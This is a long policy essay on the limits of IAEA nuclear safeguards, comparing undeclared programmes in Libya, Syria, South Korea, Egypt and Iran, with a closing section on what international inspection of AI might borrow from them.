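Libya was trying to build a bomb. It had worked on enrichment since the early 1980s, ordered 10,000 centrifuges and obtained weapon designs, according to Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb-grade plutonium* (2004). Its supplier was the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Libya also admitted importing 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Although concentrate is not pure uranium, this was well over 100 significant quantities. Libya was a long way from being able to enrich it. In 2000 and 2001 it secretly bought three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

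The IAEA did not discover Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. In October, Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found centrifuge parts on board. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, and it briefed the IAEA's Director General the next day.

Libya did some of the work in safeguarded facilities without detection. Business Recorder quotes a comment that this was "especially disturbing." The Acronym Institute reports that Libyan scientists irradiated uranium targets and separated very small quantities of plutonium from at least two of them.

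An additional protocol would probably have helped most with this smallest part of the programme, by letting inspectors take swipe samples in more rooms at the nuclear centre. It would have helped less with the centrifuges, because Khan's network hid its shipments from the governments that would have had to report them. Libya had also assembled few centrifuges and had no large plant that would show up in satellite images.

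Even after 2003, when inspectors could go wherever they asked, it took years to establish the history of Libya's nuclear program. Libya first told inspectors that it had decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with Khan's help. Members of Khan's network gave the IAEA a different account, and Libya then dated its first contact with the network about a decade earlier than it had before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

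### Syria: a reactor in the desert

The reformed system's largest known failure outside Iran was missing Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country. Construction began in mid-2001, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the nearly finished building on 6 September 2007. Other governments did not give the IAEA information that it was a reactor until April 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) says that the bombing and the "late provision of information" severely hampered the agency's work.

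The reactor was to produce 25 megawatts of heat and run on natural uranium. If it had operated 300 days a year, then by the rule of thumb of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day it would have made

25 × 300 × 1 g = 7,500 g, or 7.5 kg a year

That is almost one significant quantity. When analysts later reviewed satellite images, they could follow the construction from 2001 to August 2007, but before the bombing nobody had given them a reason to look at that part of the desert.

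Inspectors spent one day at the site, on 23 June 2008. Syria had already cleared the wreckage and levelled the ground. It let them enter every remaining building and take samples, but insisted that the site was military and unrelated to nuclear work. The inspectors noted pumps large enough to cool a reactor of that size. Laboratories then found particles of chemically processed natural uranium in the samples.

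Syria replied that the particles must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also pointed out that one sample contained three of them while four others, taken within 30 metres, had none. This was weak support for its case, since so much earth-moving would be expected to leave only a few particles. In 2010 the agency judged the missiles an unlikely source. The particles were also of a type Syria had not declared. Meanwhile, routine swipes at a small research reactor in Damascus had also turned up undeclared uranium, as *IAEA Report on Syria* (Albright and Brannan 2009) describes.

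Syria refused access to three other places that the agency linked to the reactor. Soon after the agency asked to visit, satellite images showed landscaping at the sites and workers removing large containers. The agency never used its power to request a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance. The 1992 rule on early design information was useful here because it made the failure to declare the building a breach in itself, which had not been the case with Iraq's unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat.

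Almost nothing happened for the next 13 years. In 2024, shortly before President Bashar al-Assad fell, Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related locations, and laboratories found processed uranium. In June 2025 the new government promised unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site, and in August inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. About 55 tonnes were finished fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). US officials had told reporters a few days earlier that the material was yellowcake.

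Excavators at Dair Alzour have also uncovered the reactor's cooling system. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the fuel had been made in Syria and linked one of the other locations to "planned reprocessing activities". In September the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding of non-compliance. Laboratories were still analysing samples from two further places.

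The reactor's purpose remains unresolved. Grossi called it a "very serious proliferation concern" but added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, said that there was no evidence of a weapons programme in Syria and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The plan for reprocessing is consistent with either a Syrian weapons programme or production for North Korea, but it makes it hard to believe that the reactor was for research or electricity.

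The agency's methods worked well once another government had told it where to look. Within seven months it had physical evidence from a site that Syria had tried to erase. But it could not find the fuel, seven significant quantities of natural uranium, until Syrians led inspectors to it almost 19 years after the bombing.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Scale | Who found it first | How | Delay | Protocol in force? |
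|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, plutonium | Under 40 mg separated | IAEA | Swipes | 15 years to the first trace, 22 to an admission | No |
| South Korea, laser enrichment | 200 mg of enriched uranium | South Korean government | Preparing its first protocol declaration | 4 years | Yes, for six months |
| Egypt | Laboratory experiments and unreported material | IAEA | Published papers | More than a decade for the oldest work | No |
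| Libya | 10,000 centrifuges ordered; weapon designs | US and British intelligence | Tracking smugglers, then negotiation | About 20 years | No |
| Syria, reactor | 25 megawatts, nearly complete | Foreign intelligence | Not fully public | 7 years until the IAEA heard | No |
| Syria, fuel | 73 tonnes of uranium metal | Syria's new government | Letter to the IAEA | About 19 years after the bombing | No |

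The agency was the first to find nuclear work only when the work was small and took place at institutes it already knew. Intelligence services were the first to find both programmes that might have led to a bomb. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the Iraqi exercise.

### A small centrifuge plant

The IAEA missed Syria's reactor even though it was a large building beside a river. A centrifuge plant can be much less conspicuous. DFAT judges that detecting an undeclared plant will be "very difficult" if a state has the technology and can copy its centrifuges. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view about finding such a plant from its emissions.

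Some arithmetic shows why. Iraq expected 1,000 centrifuges to yield 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. One significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, so machines of that quality could make it in a year if there were 2,800 of them. The job takes about 5,400 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Assume that crude machines use 200 kilowatt-hours per unit, several times what modern ones need. The average load is then

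5,400 × 200 / 8,760 hours ≈ 123 kilowatts

Many ordinary factories use more, so inspectors would not get the kind of clue that they got from Tarmiya's power supply.

Satellite images are evidently much better for watching a known plant grow than for finding one, as the case of North Korea shows. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had been photographing for decades. Analysts have since followed the plant from above. In November 2026 Grossi reported that North Korea had built an extension to it, although inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009.

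Because of these difficulties, DFAT thinks the best remedy is an international agreement to limit how many states have enrichment technology, rather than inspection.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

The system's success rate cannot be calculated from the known cases alone, because the number of undiscovered programmes is unknown. If the agency was first in two of four known cases, its success rate is 50% only if there were no others. If four more programmes are still hidden, the rate is 25%.

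Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two independent catches. If the first catch has *a* fish, the second has *b*, and *m* fish appear in both, the lake holds roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. This method cannot estimate the total number of undeclared nuclear cases here, because the agency independently found two (the South Korean plutonium and Egypt) and intelligence services independently found two others (Libya and Syria), so *m* is zero. The two searches also had different targets, since intelligence services care little about milligrams of nuclear material in a university-style laboratory.

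Delays in detection also make the system's record hard to judge. They run from four years to more than twenty, so a programme that began in 2015 might well not have come to light yet, and a decade with few discoveries may look worse in 2040 than it does now. Detection also depends on chance. Without a revolution in Damascus, the Syrian fuel would probably still be unrecorded.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a state without a protocol could hide a reactor or a centrifuge programme from the IAEA for years. None of them shows what the agency would find if a government cheated in a country where a protocol had long been in force.

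### Deterrence or self-selection

DFAT noted around 2009 that the major violations since 1997 had involved states without protocols: Libya, Iran and probably Syria. Supporters of the protocol can read this as evidence of deterrence, because a government that accepts wider inspection is more likely to be caught if it cheats. Sceptics can reply that governments with something to hide don't join, in which case inspections under the protocol mostly cover states that are already complying.

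South Korea signed its Additional Protocol in June 1999, and its scientists enriched uranium with lasers the following year. Signing did not deter them, perhaps because they acted without telling the government. South Korea later brought the protocol into force and declared the work. It therefore joined despite having something to hide, although the work was small in scale and its leaders may not have known about it.

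Self-selection would not make the protocol useless anyway. Suppose that one state in twenty has a hidden programme, that 90% of those states refuse the protocol, and that 20% of honest states also refuse it for reasons of their own. Among the refusers, the share with a hidden programme is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Among those that join, it is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

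The numbers are invented, but they show that analysts can use refusals to decide where to concentrate even if the protocol deters nobody. A refusal is weak evidence about any single country, since four out of five refusers in this example are honest.

The protocol also outlasts the government that signed it. A later leader who wants a bomb inherits inspectors with wide access and a long record of what each building used to contain, and has to either hide the work from them or expel them publicly. This is probably the best argument for deterrence, though it is nearly impossible to test. The evidence would be better if reluctant states also had to join. DFAT wants suppliers to make the protocol a condition of all nuclear sales, which would bring in some of those states, but joining would then be weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

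### The states that stay out

Adoption of the Additional Protocol has slowed from about five new protocols in force a year to about one. DFAT counted 89 in force around 2009, and Kerr and Nikitin counted 129 in October 2017. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* listed 141 in March 2023, plus another 13 states that had signed but not yet brought their protocols into force. The total reached 144 at the end of 2025.

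Most of the remaining states have little nuclear activity. In DFAT's count, 59 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with significant activities had at least signed a protocol or obtained the Board's approval for one. The other six were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

Brazil's main argument is about fairness. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rejects any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states have made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Managed access is meant to protect such secrets, though a government may doubt how well it works in practice.

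Argentina has tended to act with Brazil. Since the early 1990s the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC, which they present as an assurance few other states can offer. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the arrangement as an interim alternative to the protocol for sales of sensitive technology. Inspectors from a neighbour and former rival have a strong incentive to be thorough, but ABACC mainly checks declared material, so it does not replace the wider access that the protocol gives.

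Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT with nuclear plants that nobody inspects. The inequality is real, but it does not resolve the questions about Egypt's own laboratories, and those questions proved reasonable in 2004.

Saudi Arabia has argued its case less in public. It recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed an Additional Protocol. It also wants to keep the option of enriching uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

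### The US–Saudi agreement

In 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation that does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. US law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before American companies can export reactors. As of mid-November, US lawmakers had not approved the agreement with Saudi Arabia.

A separate text on inspections has gone to the IAEA for the Board's approval. *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters account in the Jerusalem Post, describes its terms. Enrichment and reprocessing may take place only on a "covered site". Inspectors may go anywhere on such a site with two hours' notice if they are already there and 24 hours' notice otherwise, the same periods as in the Additional Protocol. The text does not provide for short-notice access to places that Saudi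 Arabia has not declared.

Critics object that the agreement does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The missing access makes this worse because a country that learns to enrich at a declared plant has trained people who could build a second one, and DFAT thinks an undeclared plant would be hardest to find in such a country. The United States also had unusual leverage as the supplier, and critics fear that the next buyer will ask for the same terms.

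Grossi called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for this particular agreement. He agreed that the protocol gives more access and that many consider it the standard, and said that Saudi Arabia might adopt it later. His defence has some force if the alternative was a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, under which routine inspectors would again be limited to strategic points. The rule confining enrichment to covered sites also means that Saudi Arabia could not justify an enrichment plant found anywhere else. But Grossi has a personal interest in the matter, because he is running for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States not to veto him.

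Under these terms, inspectors could have caught Iraq's experiments at Tuwaitha and South Korea's laser experiments, but they would have had no new way to get into Tarmiya or Dair Alzour. If another government told the agency about a similar site in Saudi Arabia, the agency would have to rely on Saudi goodwill or request a special inspection. It has not requested one over a suspected hidden site since 1993, when North Korea refused.

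## Iran with and without the protocol, 2002 to 2026

Iran has applied the Additional Protocol twice and dropped it twice, so its case allows a comparison of inspections with and without the protocol that no other country's does. Iran signed the protocol but never brought it into force. Both times it applied the protocol "provisionally", by a political decision it could later reverse. It treated modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants, in much the same way.

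| Period | Additional Protocol | Modified Code 3.1 | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2003 | Not applied | Accepted in February 2003 | Exiles reveal Natanz |
| December 2003 – February 2006 | Applied | Applied | Inspectors investigate two decades of undeclared work |
| February 2006 – January 2016 | Not applied | Dropped in March 2007 | Fordow comes to light; UN sanctions |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Applied | Applied | Nuclear deal; visits to undeclared sites |
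| February 2021 – June 2025 | Not applied | Not applied | Inspectors see only declared sites; enrichment to 60% |
| Since June 2025 | Not applied | Not applied | Two wars; little or no access even to declared sites |

The comparison is imperfect because Iran applied the protocol when it was also negotiating with Western governments, and dropped it when those talks failed.

### Natanz and a workshop in Tehran

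In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters about a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, visited it in February 2003. He saw a pilot enrichment plant with more than 100 of a planned 1,000 centrifuges, and underground halls meant for over 50,000.

Iran replied that it had broken no rule by building Natanz. It was still subject to the old 180-day deadline for submitting design information, and it said no uranium had entered the plant. Iraq could have defended Ash Sharqat in the same way. That month Iran became the last country with significant nuclear activities to accept modified Code 3.1.

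Iran also said its engineers had developed the centrifuges without testing them on uranium. Inspectors doubted this and asked to take swipes at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts. Iran let them into some of the buildings in March, refused sampling in June and finally allowed it in August, after workers had renovated the premises. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002, which breached its safeguards agreement.

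Iran said the highly enriched particles came from second-hand parts it had obtained from Khan's network. In 2005 Pakistan sent parts to Vienna, and the traces on them largely supported this explanation. The swipes had therefore exposed the secret tests but did not show that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

### The first period under the protocol

Iran signed the protocol on 18 December 2003. It had made its most important admissions in the previous two months, when it faced both wider inspections and a possible report to the Security Council. As in South Korea, the prospect of closer inspection may have prompted as much disclosure as the inspections themselves.

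The protocol helped inspectors follow up these admissions, but it did not give them the right to interview scientists or read purchasing files. In September 2005 the agency asked Iran for "transparency measures" beyond the protocol, including access to people, procurement records and some military workshops. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, gives an example of why this access mattered. In 1998 Iran ordered equipment from a Russian supplier for an undeclared laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad. The supplier never delivered all of the equipment, but IAEA experts believed the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium.

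The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. On 4 February 2006, it asked ElBaradei to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying the protocol. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have reported Iran to the UN Security Council in November 2003, when Iran had no working enrichment plant at Natanz and seemed ready to negotiate. He may be right that the Board lost leverage by waiting. But Iran ended its wider cooperation as soon as the Board reported it, so an earlier report might have deprived inspectors of the two years in which they learned most.

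### Fordow and the dispute over early notice

On 29 March 2007 Iran told the agency that it was going back to the 180-day deadline, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the newer rule. The agency replied that the rule had taken effect by mutual agreement and that neither side could change it alone. The agency has the stronger argument, because a state that could drop the rule at will could do so just before starting a secret plant.

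On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the agency that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had known about the plant for some time. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station. But even with machines of the quality Iraq had planned, it could have made about one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium each year.

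Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, after dropping the rule. Satellite images that the agency bought showed construction between 2002 and 2004, then a pause, then more work from 2006. If the earlier work was for an enrichment plant, Iran should have declared it even under its own reading of the law.

The pause roughly coincides with the first period under the protocol. This is some of the best evidence that the protocol deters secret construction, but it is far from conclusive, because Iran had also promised Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment for much of that time, which could explain the pause equally well.

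Without the protocol, inspectors also had trouble getting into Parchin, a military complex where they suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb. They asked to visit one building there in early 2012 but did not get in until September 2015. By then workers had extensively altered the site. Iranian staff took swipe samples while the agency watched, and laboratories found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to be conclusive.

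### What the 2015 deal added

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock of it, in return for sanctions relief. From January 2016 it again applied both the protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and it accepted several measures that no other country had accepted.

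| Measure | Duration | What inspectors gained |
|---|---|---|
| Daily access to the enrichment plants | 15 years | Early warning of higher enrichment |
| Monitoring of the manufacture of centrifuge rotors and bellows (flexible rotor joints) | 20 years | A count of the machines Iran could build |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | A record of uranium before full safeguards begin |
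| Approval of nuclear-related imports by a joint commission | 10 years | A way to recognise purchases outside the approved channel |
| Time limit for disputes over access to undeclared places | 15 years | A decision within 24 days |

The second and third measures made a small centrifuge plant harder to hide. If inspectors count every rotor and every tonne of concentrate, a government that wants a secret plant also needs a secret rotor factory and a secret source of uranium, which gives the agency three chances to notice something instead of one.

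Critics objected most to the 24 days the process could take. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a dispute, the deal's joint commission had seven more to decide by majority, and Iran then had three to comply. That is long enough to remove documents or equipment, though not necessarily uranium dust, as the Kalaye Electric case had shown.

The Board closed the long inquiry into Iran's past weapons research in December 2015 so that the deal could go ahead. In its final assessment, the agency judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. Several of the agency's questions were still not fully answered.

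### The archive and the four sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about half a tonne of papers and discs on Iran's earlier weapons work. Israel shared them with the IAEA. That September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was also hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran.

The protocol gave the agency a way to test Israel's claims independently. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, about five months after the speech. In January 2020 they asked to visit Varamin and a place they called "Marivan". Iran refused for about seven months, although the protocol requires only 24 hours' notice. It agreed that August, after the Board had called on it to cooperate. According to the IAEA (2025), laboratories found particles of processed uranium in samples from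 all three places. Inspectors did not sample a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, in this round because workers had cleared it years before.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. According to further parts of the assessment quoted in MyInd's *Iran conducted undeclared nuclear activities at three secret sites*, Iran used a uranium metal disc at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make neutron sources, which could serve as a bomb's initiator, and stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

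The government rejected all this in a reply from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It called the documents forgeries supplied by an enemy that was also killing Iran's scientists. It said Varamin had been a sodium sulphate plant and Turquzabad a yard for scrap and ordinary goods. It also said Iran's security services had found signs of sabotage, meaning that someone had planted the particles.

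Sabotage is possible in principle, since a hostile intelligence service could obtain uranium. But it would have to explain particles at more than one site, and the agency also reported that some at Turquzabad matched others from a declared Iranian laboratory. Iran's objection is stronger against the details of what people did with the uranium in 2003, because the evidence for those relies less on the agency's own samples, which showed that uranium was present, and more on documents and photographs that outsiders cannot examine.

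Inspectors could not establish where the material and equipment from Turquzabad had gone. The agency believes that containers left the site intact in 2018, while Iran maintains that workers took them apart there. The agency also had no credible sign that a structured weapons programme like the earlier one was continuing. The visits did confirm past activities that Iran had concealed, but some 15 to 20 years late and only after another state had stolen the records.

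### What the agency lost in 2021

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led the earlier weapons work. Iran's parliament then passed a law to curtail inspections, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring.

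Inspectors still had useful rights under the older safeguards agreement. They kept visiting Natanz and Fordow and measuring the uranium there. In January 2023 they arrived at Fordow unannounced and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. The research organisation Crisis Group quotes the agency's complaint that this change affected the production of highly enriched uranium. Swipe samples from the plant contained particles enriched to almost 84%, which Iran attributed to an unintended fluctuation.

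Outside those plants, the agency could no longer monitor the rotor workshops, the ore concentrate or any undeclared place. Cameras in the workshops continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the footage, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where things are and how many exist.

This mattered more once Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Starting from 60% and leaving waste at 20%, a plant needs only about 62 units of separative work to produce one significant quantity of 90% uranium, against about 5,400 from natural uranium. Centrifuges of the quality Iraq had planned do roughly 1.9 units a year each, so finishing the job in a month would need

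62 × 12 / 1.9 ≈ 390 machines

Now suppose that analysts could estimate the output of Iran's workshops from purchases of metal and other clues, with an error of 20 centrifuges a month. Over the 52 months from February 2021 to June 2025, a steady error of that size adds up to

20 × 52 = 1,040 machines

The gap in the record could therefore hide more than twice as many centrifuges as such a plant would need. Iran's newer models are also considerably better than Iraq's would have been.

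Full access later would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them and compare the total with factory records, but Iran would have written those records while nobody was checking. If Iran left a centrifuge out of the records and also hid it from inspectors, the comparison would show no discrepancy. Inspectors in South Africa did reconstruct years of unobserved production, but they had the government's help and were accounting for uranium. Physical laws relate the amounts of uranium in feed, product and waste, so inspectors can check those amounts against each other, but they have no similar check for centrifuge rotors.

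### The finding of June 2025 and the first war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place.

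Iran had long disputed that modified Code 3.1 obliged it to give early notice of new facilities. If it had given that notice, inspectors could have seen the site long before the war. Instead, they had one day's notice and did not know the site's exact location.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi to the Board, lists seven damaged plants that had held nuclear material. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

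On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites but did not get into the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

### The uranium nobody can check

The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60%, the whole stock contains

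440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

which is between ten and eleven significant quantities. Under the agency's own timeliness goal, inspectors should check such material every month.

The agency and Western governments think most of Iran's enriched uranium survived the bombing, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Grossi believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance but could not show what the vehicles carried. In February 2026 the agency told Iran about the traffic and asked to check the stock there.

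Even with complete access, inspectors might not be able to account for the whole stock. If bombing scattered or buried a tenth of it beyond recovery, the missing part would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would then have to decide whether that material was under rubble or in another tunnel, with no record of movements since June 2025.

### The second war

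The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped again. According to Grossi's report, the war damaged a heavy water plant, entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

Inspections have resumed only at Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. A US–Iranian memorandum in mid-June briefly raised hopes of more inspections. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected them to go ahead and was working out the details. The truce did not hold, and the inspectors did not return to the other sites.

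On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any such action.

By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant. Inspectors have never been inside it and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in the same tunnel network as Iran's 60% enriched uranium. If so, Iran may have its last enrichment plant, with an unknown number of centrifuges, beside that uranium.

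### Iran's case and the replies

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi (2026), told the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. He argued that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence of a breach. But a state also breaches its agreement by withholding reports and access, and the North Korean case had shown that the Board does not need proof of diversion to find non-compliance.

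Najafi's main legal argument was that war had made inspections impossible. He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend an obligation that events have made impossible to carry out, and noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors. The argument is persuasive for days of active bombing and for collapsed tunnels, but much weaker for intact laboratories in Tehran, given that Iran could receive inspectors at Bushehr, whose site had also come under attack that spring. The agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. The IAEA's Board had already resolved in June that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

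Iran has a stronger argument when it talks about how others might use the information. Governments on the Board receive the agency's reports, and one of them is at war with Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a statement in which Iran said it had no "solid guarantee" that attackers would not use what inspectors learned. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The exact location of the uranium enriched to 60% would be useful to a government that wanted to destroy or seize it. The agency's confidentiality rules give little reassurance, because they were written mostly with commercial secrets in mind and because the Board needs some account of the uranium to do its job.

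None of this proves that inspectors leaked anything. Attackers did not need a leak to know about Natanz and Fordow, because published IAEA reports had described the work there for years. Secrecy would protect the uranium from bombing, but it would also hide a decision to build a nuclear weapon, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart.

Iran has also set conditions. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. In November he ruled out inspections as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported. The first demand is harder to accept because Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement, which was meant to be such a procedure. Grossi had told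 the Board on the first day of the 2025 war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law, but he did not give the explicit condemnation Iran wants.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran in November of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Two months earlier, Iran's president had said the country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. The agency made a more modest proposal, asking Iran to consider gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return (Stephanie Liechtenstein, AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks.

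### Consent and enforcement

Inspectors in Iran were most effective where they had regular access and something physical to measure. Until June 2025 they knew the size of Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60% to within a few kilograms, and they detected an unreported change inside a plant built under a mountain. They were much less effective at finding undeclared sites. Exiles or intelligence services led them to Natanz and Turquzabad, and foreign intelligence knew of Fordow before Iran declared it.

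The bombing destroyed or badly damaged enrichment plants, which inspectors have no power to do, but it also ended the count of Iran's uranium. Governments still have to worry about the stockpile, but they no longer know its size and enrichment as they did before the war, and it may be smaller or may have been moved.

The agency's main response to a refusal is to tell other governments, and Iran has repeatedly reacted by reducing the agency's access. It stopped applying the protocol after the referral of 2006, removed cameras as the Board criticised it in June 2022 and cancelled the Cairo agreement after the resolution of November 2025. Reporting is still justified, because a Board that kept quiet to protect access would reward the refusal. But these losses mean that a report has to lead to something that matters more to the state than keeping inspectors out.

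Goldschmidt proposed in 2008 that the Security Council decide in advance what would happen once the Board found a state in non-compliance. At the agency's request, the Council would order wider access for a limited time, including to people and documents. A state that still refused would lose all military cooperation with other countries. This would shorten the kind of bargaining that went on for years after Natanz. However, all five permanent members would have to agree to bind themselves before they knew which ally was involved, and the proposal does not address cases in which one of the five is bombing the state under inspection.

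On 7 December 2026 Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised negotiations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

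## What an AI inspectorate could borrow

No international body inspects AI. As of late 2026, companies decide what to publish about their most advanced systems and who gets access to them, and governments are still discussing what to ask of these companies. The UN Security Council met on AI and international security in September. In November, the Secretary-General urged governments to set up safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

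Some companies have started to report on themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits and each promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its systems well enough. His main measure was "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

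Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, doubts that anyone can govern AI as a whole. He told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that the world of algorithms was too complex to put Russia, China and the United States "in one bag". He would rather work with the leading companies, as his agency does with Russia's Rosatom, to obtain minimum guarantees. Someone would still have to check those guarantees, and several researchers have asked which of the IAEA's methods would help.

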